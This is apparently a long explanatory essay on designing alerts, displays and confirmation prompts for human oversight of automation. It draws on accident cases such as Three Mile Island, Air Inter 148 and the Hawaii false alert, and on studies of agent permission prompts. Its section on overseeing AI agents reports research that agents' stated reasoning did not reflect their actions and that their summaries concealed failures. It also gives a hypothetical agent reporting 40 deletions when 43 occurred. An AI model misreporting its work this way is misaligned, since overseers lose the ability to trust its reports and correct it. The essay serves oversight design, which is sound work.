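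A voice can also help for reasons unrelated to its words. In a study published in 2019, Smith and colleagues tested smoke alarms on 176 sleeping children. A conventional high-pitched tone woke about half of them, while recordings of the mother's voice woke nearly nine in ten. Recordings with the child's name, with instructions to leave the room, or with both worked about equally well. The advantage therefore seems to have come mainly from the sound of the voice, and the study is not evidence that specific instructions speed up a response.

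These experiments are old, small or far removed from a control room. Advisers to the FAA (2024) still saw an urgent need for research on how alerts should direct a crew's attention and guide its response. The manufacturers' association GAMA has since published a method for choosing representative pilots for such tests, listed in its *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*. Representative pilots matter because a company's test pilots may understand an alert that an ordinary crew would not.

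### Asking a person a question

Machines use yes-or-no questions because they are quick to answer, but a one-word answer can hide a misunderstanding. In Austin, "No" could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the agent could not see them. Asking the person to describe the scene, with a question such as "What are the bus's lights and stop arms doing?", separates these cases and makes the person look for the relevant detail. Free-text answers would be slow to write and hard for software to interpret, so a short list of possible observations is usually the best compromise.

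Wording can also push people towards an answer. In 1975, Elizabeth Loftus and Guido Zanni showed students a film of a car accident, then asked some whether they had seen "the" broken headlight and others whether they had seen "a" broken headlight. When such a question was about something that had not appeared in the film, students asked about "the" object gave about twice as many false "yes" answers, and far fewer of them said they did not know. A machine's question "Has the worker waved us through?" similarly implies that there is a worker and that a wave is likely. The effect may be weaker for an agent looking at live video than for a witness relying on memory.

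The person should also know what each answer will cause, as the FAA's 2003 standard recommends for decisions in general. Suppose driving on wrongly would do 100 times as much harm as waiting needlessly. The car should then move only if the agent is more than 99% sure the way is clear. An agent who is 70% sure and sees only "Is the way clear?" may honestly answer "Yes", unaware that this makes the car move.

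Showing the consequences of an answer may bias what people report. An agent under pressure to shorten a queue might choose whichever answer gets the car moving. Designers can reduce this temptation by asking for the observation first, then showing the resulting action before the agent sends the answer. Managers can help by not judging agents on speed alone.

A question also needs a "cannot tell" option, because without one a person who is unsure has to guess. Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine showed the value of such an option in 1981, after staging an act of vandalism in front of students. When the culprit was missing from a line-up, 78% of witnesses still picked someone if the instructions implied that the culprit was there. Only 33% did so when the instructions said that the culprit might be absent and the form let witnesses say so. When the culprit was present, witnesses were no less accurate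 with the second set of instructions.

Some people will use "cannot tell" to avoid effort. Survey researchers have found that offering a "no opinion" option attracts people who could have given a meaningful answer with more thought. The option also adds work. If one answer in ten is "cannot tell" and each leads to another full review, the workload rises by about 10%. That is a modest increase on an ordinary day, but a team already at capacity would fall behind. After a "cannot tell" answer, the machine should provide a better view or send the question to a second person, because repeating the question with the same image encourages guessing.

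### Rewriting a question

Suppose a driverless truck has stopped at roadworks, where a worker holds a sign with "STOP" on one side and "SLOW" on the other. A remote agent gets the question "Worker no longer stopping traffic?" and can choose "Yes" or "No". An agent who sees the "SLOW" side might answer "No", meaning that the worker is no longer stopping traffic, while the software treats "No" as confirmation that the worker still is. If the sign showed "STOP", an agent might answer "Yes", meaning that the worker is stopping traffic, and the truck would drive into the roadworks.

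A better version is: "The truck is waiting at roadworks. Which side of the worker's sign faces the truck now?"

| Answer | What the truck will do |
|---|---|
| STOP | Keep waiting |
| SLOW | Drive through the roadworks at low speed |
| No sign, or a different signal | Keep waiting and open a live call with a second agent |
| Cannot tell | Keep waiting and send another camera view |

The new question contains no negative, and it asks about something the agent can see rather than for a judgement about traffic. The word "now" directs the agent's attention to the current image. Only one of the four answers moves the truck, so a guess or a slip of the finger is less likely to cause harm. The third answer leads to a conversation because the list cannot cover every situation. The software should also keep waiting, and report the disagreement, if the agent chooses "SLOW" while the truck's own cameras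 detect "STOP".

### How AI systems express uncertainty

A language model's weak guesses can be as fluent as its well-supported answers. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared the accuracy of several models' answers with how accurate people believed them to be. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better. The models are now old, but the finding about length probably still applies because it concerns human readers.

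The exact wording of a hedge also affects how people respond to it. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a simulated AI search tool. Answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made participants less likely to agree with the tool and more accurate overall. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant. An overseer also needs to know what to check, so a specific message such as "I could not read the dose on the second page" is more useful than a general hedge. A hedge on every answer soon becomes uninformative because it doesn't distinguish the doubtful answers from the rest.

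Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, treat plain language as a requirement for oversight because reviewers cannot correct what they do not understand. Their system generates medication instructions for patients, including people with cognitive disabilities. It checks each text for readability and agreement with the prescription data, and sends doubtful ones to a human reviewer before release. The paper reports no results from users, so it does not establish that reviewers catch more errors this way. Jerry and colleagues also caution that automatic readability scores are a poor substitute for checking whether people understand a text. Designers can test understanding by showing an alert or question to a few intended users and asking them what it means and what they would do next.

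## Showing what the machine is doing

Alerts cover the problems a designer foresaw. To catch any other error, a person has to know what the machine is doing, which they learn mostly from its display. The table lists the four things a display has to show, using an automatic pump filling a 2,000-litre tank as an example.

| What the display must show | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
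| The command the machine received | "Fill to 80%" | Nobody notices a mistyped target |
| What the machine is in fact doing | Measured level 62%, measured flow 40 litres a minute | A blocked pipe looks like normal filling |
| Its mode | "Automatic: hand control is off" | A person turns a dial that has no effect |
| What it will do next | "Stops at 80%, in 9 minutes" | A person learns of a wrong step only after it has happened |

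Comparing the command with the measurement exposes a fault only if the two come from different sources. If the pump's software calculates the flow from its own command, the display will show 40 litres a minute even when the pipe is blocked. At the Milford Haven refinery, the control system showed a closed valve as open.

### Three Mile Island: a lamp wired to the command

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to let out the rising pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

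The control room had a lamp for this valve, and when it went out, the operators thought the valve was closed. The lamp showed only whether the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, so it could not reveal that the valve was stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the plant had installed the lamp after the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

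Other instruments gave clues. The pipe downstream of the valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking for some time and the operators were used to high readings. The gauge for the tank that collected the escaping water was behind the main panel, out of sight. Another gauge made the cooling system appear too full, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor core eventually melted.

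More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A printer recorded the alarms in order, which should have helped the operators reconstruct events, but it fell more than two and a half hours behind and at one point jammed. Its latest line described the plant as it had been before the valve was isolated.

The operators also had to combine readings for themselves. The display showed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water but, as the President's Commission noted, did not directly indicate that the combination meant the water was turning to steam. Water at 305°C is liquid at 150 bar but boils at 90 bar, so operators cannot tell from either reading alone whether there is danger. They can read a display of the margin, such as "37 degrees below boiling", without a calculation or table.

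Other investigations had blamed operator error. The commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, and it called their action the major factor. But it found that their training was greatly deficient and that the procedures could be read as supporting what they did. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had asked for clear instructions after operators elsewhere made a similar mistake, but none had been issued. Given all this, the commission thought such an accident was eventually inevitable.

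It also concluded that a few fairly cheap improvements to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to show the actual position of such valves and how close the coolant is to boiling. Position sensors can also fail, so when the measurement is missing, a display should show "position unknown" rather than the commanded position.

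### Air Inter 148: one knob for two units

The lamp at Three Mile Island misled operators about a valve. In a mode error, every instrument can work correctly while the person misunderstands what a setting means.

On the Airbus A320 of the early 1990s, pilots could set the autopilot's descent as either an angle or a vertical speed. Both modes used the same knob and small display window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "3.3", and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "33".

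On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was approaching Strasbourg at night and in cloud. The captain had correctly calculated a descent angle of 3.3 degrees for the approach. The aircraft instead descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

Vertical speed is ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the descent angle. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 14,200 feet of ground a minute, and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.058, so the correct vertical speed was about 820 feet per minute, a quarter of the actual one. The aircraft lost about 2,400 feet in the 58 seconds between the start of the descent and the impact, compared with about 800 feet at the intended rate.

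The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) did not establish with certainty why this happened. The investigators considered it "quite probable" that the crew had confused the modes or entered the wrong value, and very improbable that the control panel had malfunctioned. They found several features that made such an error easier to make and harder to notice:

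- The numbers in the window were three times as large as the letters showing the mode.
- The button for changing mode was some distance from the knob, and an identical button with a different function was right beside it.
- The main flight display repeated the selected heading, altitude and speed, but not the selected descent.
- A box drew attention to each mode change for ten seconds, but a pilot had to look within about two degrees of the letters to read them.
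- The needle for vertical speed stopped at 2,000 feet per minute. Beyond that, the pilot had to read a two-digit number.

That number was amber for roughly the last 40 seconds. The captain extended the airbrakes 28 seconds before impact, so he had evidently noticed the aircraft was going too fast, but neither pilot questioned the descent. Both were busy lining the aircraft up with the runway after a late change of plan.

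The report gives at least as much weight to the crew and the airline. The pilots had only 162 and 61 hours on the A320, left out many required call-outs and did not check their height against their distance from the runway. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. The investigators could not show that the layout alone caused the error. They judged the display suitable for normal flight but too weak to warn a crew that had already entered a wrong setting.

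Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed in four digits. This doesn't stop a pilot from choosing the wrong mode, but "3300" is much harder to mistake for "3.3". The Ministry of Transport and Tourism also recommended better training and advised airlines not to pair pilots who were both new to an aircraft type.

### Asiana 214: an automatic throttle that had stopped controlling speed

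On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was too high as it approached San Francisco in clear weather. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes how the pilot chose an autopilot mode to descend faster. The aircraft was below the altitude set on the panel, so it began to climb instead. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, where it does not control speed.

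None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. At 500 feet the aircraft was at the correct speed of 137 knots, but it was slowing quickly and the engines were idling. The crew recognised the problem at about 200 feet but didn't try to abort the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. It struck a seawall short of the runway at a little over 100 knots, and three passengers died.

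The automatic throttle made no sound, but the cockpit's mode display showed HOLD, according to an article from the trade publisher Informa Markets. The article adds that experienced 777 pilots called the problem the "FLCH trap", after the autopilot mode involved. HOLD had a sensible purpose. Roger Cox, who led the operational side of the NTSB's investigation, explains that pilots of older aircraft had to disengage the automatic throttle to make a temporary adjustment, and hold mode let them move the levers without doing so. But a pilot who expects the throttle to protect the speed can't tell from the word HOLD that it won't, which a label such as "Speed not controlled" would have made clear.

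The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's actions, including unintentionally deactivating speed control and failing to monitor speed. It said the contributing factors included fatigue, poor supervision by the instructor, and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described inadequately. *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01* concludes that simpler design and better training could each reduce this kind of error.

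AIN's *Asiana 214*, a news report on the board's hearing, says that some of the airline's instructors did not understand the automatic throttle very well themselves. The instructors would have needed training first. According to NTSB's *Operational Factors*, slides from the same investigation, Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The pilots therefore had little practice at noticing when the automation had stopped helping.

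Asiana was not unusual in this. In the 1990s, David Learmount reported that an FAA-led international review had found pilots "too frequently had limited understanding" of what their automation could do and how it behaved.

### USS John S. McCain: steering from the wrong console

A ship's bridge crew needs to know which console is in control. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain was approaching the crowded Singapore Strait. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed, and ordered another sailor to take over the throttles at the neighbouring console. The crew accidentally moved the steering there as well.

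The helmsman turned the wheel, nothing happened, and he reported a loss of steering. The steering gear was working normally, but it was responding to a console where nobody was steering. The rudder had moved to the centre during the transfer, and because the ship had needed a little right rudder to stay on course, it began to swing left. The crew then tried to slow down, but the controls for the two propeller shafts were not linked, and the sailor at the throttles at first slowed only the left one, which tightened the turn. About three minutes after the helmsman's report, the destroyer collided with the tanker Alnic MC, and ten sailors died.

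The NTSB found that the probable cause was a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It also found that the design of the touch-screen controls made the errors more likely. The crew was using a backup steering mode in which one console could take control without confirmation at the other. The Navy later decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers.

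A large message in front of the helmsman reading "Steering is at the next console" would have let the helmsman tell a broken rudder from a wheel that was not connected to the rudder. The two feel the same at the wheel, but a broken rudder calls for emergency steering from the stern, while an unconnected wheel calls for one press of a button.

### Showing changes that are coming, or not coming

People can also be caught out when an expected change of mode does not happen. *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, by NASA researcher Immanuel Barshi (2024), gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which strayed into Soviet airspace in 1983 and was shot down. Its pilots apparently did not realise that the autopilot was still holding a compass heading and had never switched to following the planned route.

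Barshi argues that automated systems need to show their current state, any change about to happen, and any case where the conditions for a change are not met. Designers most easily overlook the last, because nothing happens to prompt a message. For flight 007, a suitable display might have read, "Still holding heading. Too far from the route to follow it."

### Measuring what an operator knows

Accident investigators have to infer from recordings what people knew, but researchers running a simulator can ask participants what they know. The best-known method for this is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Endsley developed in the 1980s.

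The researchers first list what an operator needs to know to do the job. They then run a realistic scenario, freezing the simulation and blanking the screens at moments the operator can't predict. The operator answers a few questions, and the researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record before the scenario continues. For the Strasbourg approach, they could ask whether the autopilot was holding an angle or a vertical speed (perception), whether the aircraft was above or below its planned path (understanding), and how high it would be in 30 seconds (anticipation).

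Scores need a correction for guessing. If a question has two possible answers and people who don't know pick one at random, the share who really know is (*c* − *g*) / (1 − *g*), where *c* is the share of correct answers and *g* is the chance of guessing right. If 70% of pilots name the right mode out of two, only about 40% of all the pilots knew it.

Endsley tested whether the freezes themselves change what people do and found that a few short stops had no measurable effect on performance. A more serious objection is that the method tests memory. An operator who can't recall a pressure but can find it on the screen in half a second may be perfectly safe. Frank Durso and colleagues therefore developed an alternative that leaves the screens on and times the answers, but a question can direct the operator's attention to something they had missed. Asking operators to rate their own awareness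 is easier than either method but much less useful, since the pilots near Strasbourg would probably have rated theirs as adequate.

### Does more automation make people worse at taking over?

Barshi distinguishes being in the loop (controlling the machine directly) from being on the loop (supervising it, ready to step in). A person who loses track of the machine while supervising is out of the loop. Good displays should prevent this, but there is evidence that a display with all the right information may not be enough.

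In an experiment that Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995, participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system. Automation ranged from none, through advice they could ignore, to a system that made every decision. When the system failed, participants had to decide for themselves. Those who had worked with automation took longer to decide, and those who had used full automation took longest. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

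In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on how the degree of automation affects the people using it. More automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as the machine worked. When it failed, people with more automation did worse and had lower situation awareness. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The losses were most likely when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information.

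Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged it in 2020. They tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find the expected trade-off between routine performance and coping with failure. They argued that results from students doing simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to complex work. In a reply, Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accepted that the degree of automation had shown no effect in that study but denied that the study was a proper test of their claim.

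Both sides may be partly right. Professional operators know the process, have many instruments besides the automation's display and work alongside colleagues, all of which could protect them. Air traffic controllers similarly coped well with false alerts because they had the radar picture. But licensed operators are hard to recruit, so studies of them tend to be small, and a small study can miss a real difference. The laboratory results probably apply better to a new user with one screen than to a trained crew in a full control room.

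Even if the effect is real, less automation is not always safer. Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 operations. With moderate automation, people make 5 routine errors per 1,000 operations and mishandle 20% of the machine's failures, an average of 0.2 failures. With high automation, they make 1 routine error and mishandle 60% of the failures, an average of 0.6. High automation therefore does less harm overall unless a mishandled failure is more than ten times as bad as a routine error, as it often is in a cockpit or a reactor.

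### Displays for overseeing AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files, searching the web or sending messages. People who oversee agents face the old display problems in a new form. An agent records nearly everything it does, but the record is far longer than anyone can read, and much of it is the agent's own description of its work.

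Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the stream of information an overseer is supposed to follow, including the agent's written reasoning, plans, tool choices and exchanges with other components, all produced quickly and spread over several places. If an agent writes 1,000 words a minute and its overseer reads 240, then after an hour the overseer has more than three hours of reading left, which is a longer delay than the printer had at Three Mile Island.

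A summary is the natural solution, but an agent's summary is its own account of what it did and can be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions, and in which their reports concealed failures. They also cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Like the lamp at Three Mile Island, a plan shows only what is supposed to happen.

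*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that reviews other people's evidence and does not test a display of its own. It mainly claims that overseeing agents weakens the abilities oversight requires, based partly on studies of other kinds of automation and on developers' own reports. Its narrower point about self-reports needs less evidence, because an overseer who saw only an agent's summaries could not tell which ones were wrong, even if 99% were right.

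The better approach is to take each part of the display from a source outside the agent wherever one exists.

| What the overseer needs to know | Weak source | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent was asked to do | The agent's restatement of the task | The user's own instruction, with later changes and limits |
| What it has done | The agent's summary | Records kept by the systems it used, such as a database or a payment service |
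| Its mode | A label such as "Working" | What it can change now, and whether it is using a test copy or the live system |
| What it will do next | The plan it wrote at the start | Its next action that cannot be undone, and the time left to stop it |

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove old test accounts, and the agent reports removing 40, but the database recorded 43 deletions. The display should show this difference at the top, with the names of the three extra accounts. The overseer can check three names in a few seconds but would probably miss them in a log of 60,000 words.

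The agent must not be able to edit the independent records of its actions. Even then, the records can show that it deleted 40 accounts but not whether those were the right ones, so the overseer also needs to see a sample of the accounts. Some harm also barely shows up in a count, such as a confidential paragraph in an email that the agent was supposed to send.

Agents that ask for approval as they go show the overseer each step, but frequent requests cause fatigue. A series of reasonable steps can still produce a result the user never intended, so the overseer needs to see the overall state of the task as well as the next command.

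### What a better interface changed in practice

Most experiments on oversight last an hour or two. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each week the tutors read at least five anonymised conversations and gave feedback on how the assistant had behaved.

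The tutors found the work repetitive, felt cut off from the students and could not tell whether their feedback made any difference. The researchers made six changes to the interface for the last weeks of the study. A filter let the tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on, and they found the work more stimulating. Being able to share cases with other tutors gave them a sense of community. They still could not tell whether their feedback mattered.

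Those doubts were reasonable, because the team used the feedback only once to update the assistant. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it affected students. Faas and colleagues conclude that the missing sense of impact was a problem with the oversight itself, which no interface could fix. The tutors could see the command they had given but not its effect, and a better display could only have shown them that their comments had not yet changed anything.

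The study cannot show that the filter made oversight more effective, because it had eight participants and no count of the errors they caught or missed. But it suggests that a display for long-term use should show overseers whether anyone corrected the faults they flagged and whether those faults came back, partly to keep them motivated and partly so they can catch corrections that silently failed.

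### When more information helps

Companies often respond to an oversight problem by showing the overseer more information. A review of 17 studies by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues found that displays showing more of an automated system's workings tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload. Most of those displays were carefully designed for one task, which is very different from giving the overseer a full log.

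Showing people how a system works can also make them worse at checking it. In an experiment published in 2021 by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Those who could see how the model calculated its prices were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them.

The difference seems to depend on whether the display or the person has to interpret the data. The margin to boiling is extra information, but it replaces two readings and a calculation, so the operator has less to do. When a display adds a hundred lines of an agent's reasoning, the overseer has to find the relevant one and judge whether it is true. That detail is useful to an investigator with a day to spare, but an overseer with a minute needs to see first whatever differs from the command or is about to become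 irreversible, with the full reasoning one click away.

Developers can test such a display by adapting the freeze method. They pause an agent partway through a realistic task, hide the screen, and ask the overseer what the agent has changed, what it has permission to change and what it will do next. They then compare the answers with the system's records. If overseers do no better with the detailed display than with a simple one, the added detail only takes up their time.

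## Designing confirmation prompts that people read

A display helps only while somebody is looking at it, but a confirmation prompt stops the machine from acting until somebody answers. People can still answer a prompt without reading it, and they tend to do so more often as they see more prompts.

### Why people stop reading prompts

Most prompts concern harmless actions, so people come to expect the next one to be harmless. Approving takes a single keystroke, while refusing stops the work and leaves the person to find out what was wrong and try something else. A dangerous request usually looks just like the harmless ones before it, so nothing makes the person pause.

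Suppose an AI agent asks for approval 100 times a day, one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and reading a request properly takes 15 seconds. A careful user spends 25 minutes a day reading and meets a dangerous request about once every ten days, so catching each one takes more than four hours of reading. If the damage would usually take an hour to repair, approving everything is quicker. The computer scientist Cormac Herley argued in 2009 that people who ignore security advice are often rational in this sense. The argument is weaker when a few of the mistakes are catastrophic, or when the harm falls on somebody else, such as the employer whose database the agent deletes.

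Nurses reason similarly about alarms that are usually needless. But unlike ignoring an alarm, which only delays help, approving a dangerous request starts the harm.

Habituation is another reason people overlook prompts. In 2014, Anderson, Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked repeatedly at images of software. Activity in visual processing areas fell sharply, and it fell more for security warnings than for ordinary programs. The researchers concluded that habituation is a natural consequence of how the brain works rather than a sign of laziness. Their next study found a dramatic drop after only the second exposure, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015).

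Behaviour outside the laboratory is better evidence than brain scans of whether someone would approve a dangerous action, because brain activity can weaken just from a familiar image taking less effort to recognise. In *Tuning out security warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the private data each app could use. By the end, people heeded the warnings much less if they always looked the same. When the warnings changed their appearance from one time to the next, adherence fell more slowly and was still high.

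Earlier experiments had similar results. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found that warnings held attention better when their appearance varied, as measured by brain scans and mouse movements. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) found that this advantage lasted through a five-day experiment. All these studies come from one research group. Varying a prompt's appearance can make people look again, but a new colour or border gives them no information about the action, so the prompt must also contain something worth reading.

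### Citigroup: 711 warnings and two buttons

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The order screen had separate fields for value and quantity, and the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. This meant 58 million units of a share index priced at about $7,684 each, so the software prepared orders in 349 stocks with a total value of $444 billion. These details come from the *Final Notice* (2024) in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explained why it was fining the firm.

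The trader did check the size of the order, but in a field that relied on a price feed, which was not working that day. The software used −1 in place of the missing price, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, showing 18 at a time. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override, which the pop-up allowed without scrolling through the list. The most useful warning concerned the total value of the basket, but it gave no figure and read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

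According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which fined the firm, 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks that a trader could not override. These removed $248 billion of orders. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, "Final Trade Confirmation", which showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended.

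Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes. The firm lost $48 million on the trade and paid fines of about £62 million.

Both regulators criticised the first pop-up, which the PRA said traders could easily click through. A single line giving the total would have been much better than 711 lines about its parts. The second pop-up was short and gave the total, but it failed too. By then the trader had already checked the value, seen the expected number and dismissed a long list, so another request for confirmation may have looked like a formality.

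The regulators put more weight on the London desk's lack of a hard limit on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the whole order, and Citigroup added one at $4 billion eleven days after the mistake. Blocking an order that no trader on the desk could ever have a good reason to place is safer than asking the trader to confirm it.

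### Hawaii: a prompt that the officer may have answered sincerely

Investigators' findings suggest that the false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 may not have been another case of someone clicking through a prompt, although it looks like one. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented the first findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

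At 8:05 a.m., a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency began an unannounced drill by playing the officers on duty a recording that imitated a call from the US military. The recording opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it included the sentence "This is not a drill", contrary to the script for drills. One officer opened a menu that listed live and test alerts together and selected the live alert. The software displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" and the officer clicked "yes". At 8:07, the alert went out to phones, televisions and radios across the state.

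Hawaii's alert software used the same prompt for a test as for a real attack, and did not show the message again before sending it. The state's investigator, Oliveira (2018), found in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* that the agency had practised the missile checklist 26 times. Staff had presumably learned from this practice that "yes" was the right answer. Oliveira recommended that the prompt name the action, as in "Are you sure you want to send a 'Real World Ballistic Missile Alert'".

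Oliveira's prompt would help an officer who had picked the wrong line in the menu. But this officer said in a written statement that they believed the attack was real, because they had heard "This is not a drill" and had not heard "exercise". They would therefore have answered "yes" to Oliveira's prompt also. Wiley cautioned that the FCC could not fully judge the statement because the officer refused an interview, but noted that the officer had correctly recalled a sentence that should not have been in the recording. Colleagues told Oliveira that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before.

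Psychologists distinguish between slips, in which people do something other than what they intended, and mistakes, in which the intention itself is wrong. Confirmation prompts are suited to catching slips. The Citigroup trader made a slip, and a prompt that drew attention to the real total could have stopped the trade. If the officer's statement is true, the Hawaii alert was a mistake. Asking people whether they are sure does little to correct a false belief, because they are already confident in it.

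A check can catch a mistake only if it draws on information that the person making the mistake lacks. In Hawaii, the officer's colleagues had that information, because they had heard the word "exercise" and knew there was no attack. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee on behalf of the FCC that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert. Hawaii's emergency management agency introduced that requirement for all alerts and tests. But a missile from North Korea could reach Hawaii in about 20 minutes, and each minute the approval takes leaves people less time to find shelter. Two officers in the same room can also both misunderstand the same call.

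The agency was even less prepared to correct a false alert than to prevent one. Phones in the control room received the alert at 8:08, so the staff knew almost at once what had happened. They cancelled it at 8:12, which stopped the system from repeating the message but did not tell anyone it was false. According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the first authoritative correction appeared on social media at 8:20, 13 minutes after the alert. A correction did not go out through the alert system itself until 8:45.

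Much of that delay was avoidable. The agency had no correction message ready and wrongly believed it had to consult the federal emergency agency before sending one. Its planners had already seen the need for an "all clear" message, and Oliveira concluded that developing one in the preceding two months would have prevented the delay. The agency added an "all clear" option to the menu 11 days after the false alert.

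### What 1,053 testers approved

Accident reports don't show how often prompts fail, because prompts that work aren't investigated. A large recent measurement covers Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of the agent's permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. However, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

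Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If 999 requests in 1,000 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. The rejected plans suggest that people read plans, but a user may reject a plan for choosing a clumsy method or misunderstanding the task, so the rejections don't show that people would spot a dangerous step.

To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, since only the text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

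Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits habituation, but fatigue explains only part of the result, because most testers approved the command even when they were fresh. Showing the same people fewer prompts might keep their catch rate near 17%, which is still poor. Many testers may not have understood what the command would do, or may not have cared.

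There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure applies to developers at work. The testers worked in a test environment, with no project of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful or more eager to finish. Anthropic also does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the decline could partly reflect which testers reached the later prompts, since people who approve everything quickly get to their fiftieth prompt sooner.

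Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment to justify replacing most of the prompts with its own automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, including nearly all of those the testers had stopped. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison accepted that confirmation fatigue is real, but pointed out that the automatic check would have let 11% of the commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about the check's resistance to deliberate attacks.

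Even so, Anthropic's data on ordinary use suggest that the prompts were failing. About 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. If prompts annoy people enough, those who know how to turn them off will eventually do so and lose the protection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

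### Browser warnings: a better record

People pay much more attention to some prompts than these results suggest. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed 25.4 million security warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome during ordinary use in May and June 2013. Some warned that a site was known to spread malicious software or steal passwords. Others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser could not verify a site's identity.

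| Warning | Clicks needed to continue | Share of warnings that people clicked through |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, dangerous site | 1 | About a tenth |
| Chrome, dangerous site | 2 | About a quarter |
| Firefox, identity not verified | 3 | 33.0% |
| Chrome, identity not verified | 1 | 70.2% |

Some other factor must matter more than the number of clicks in whether people continue past a warning. People continued less often when identity warnings required more clicks, but for dangerous sites, Chrome required more clicks and people still continued more often.

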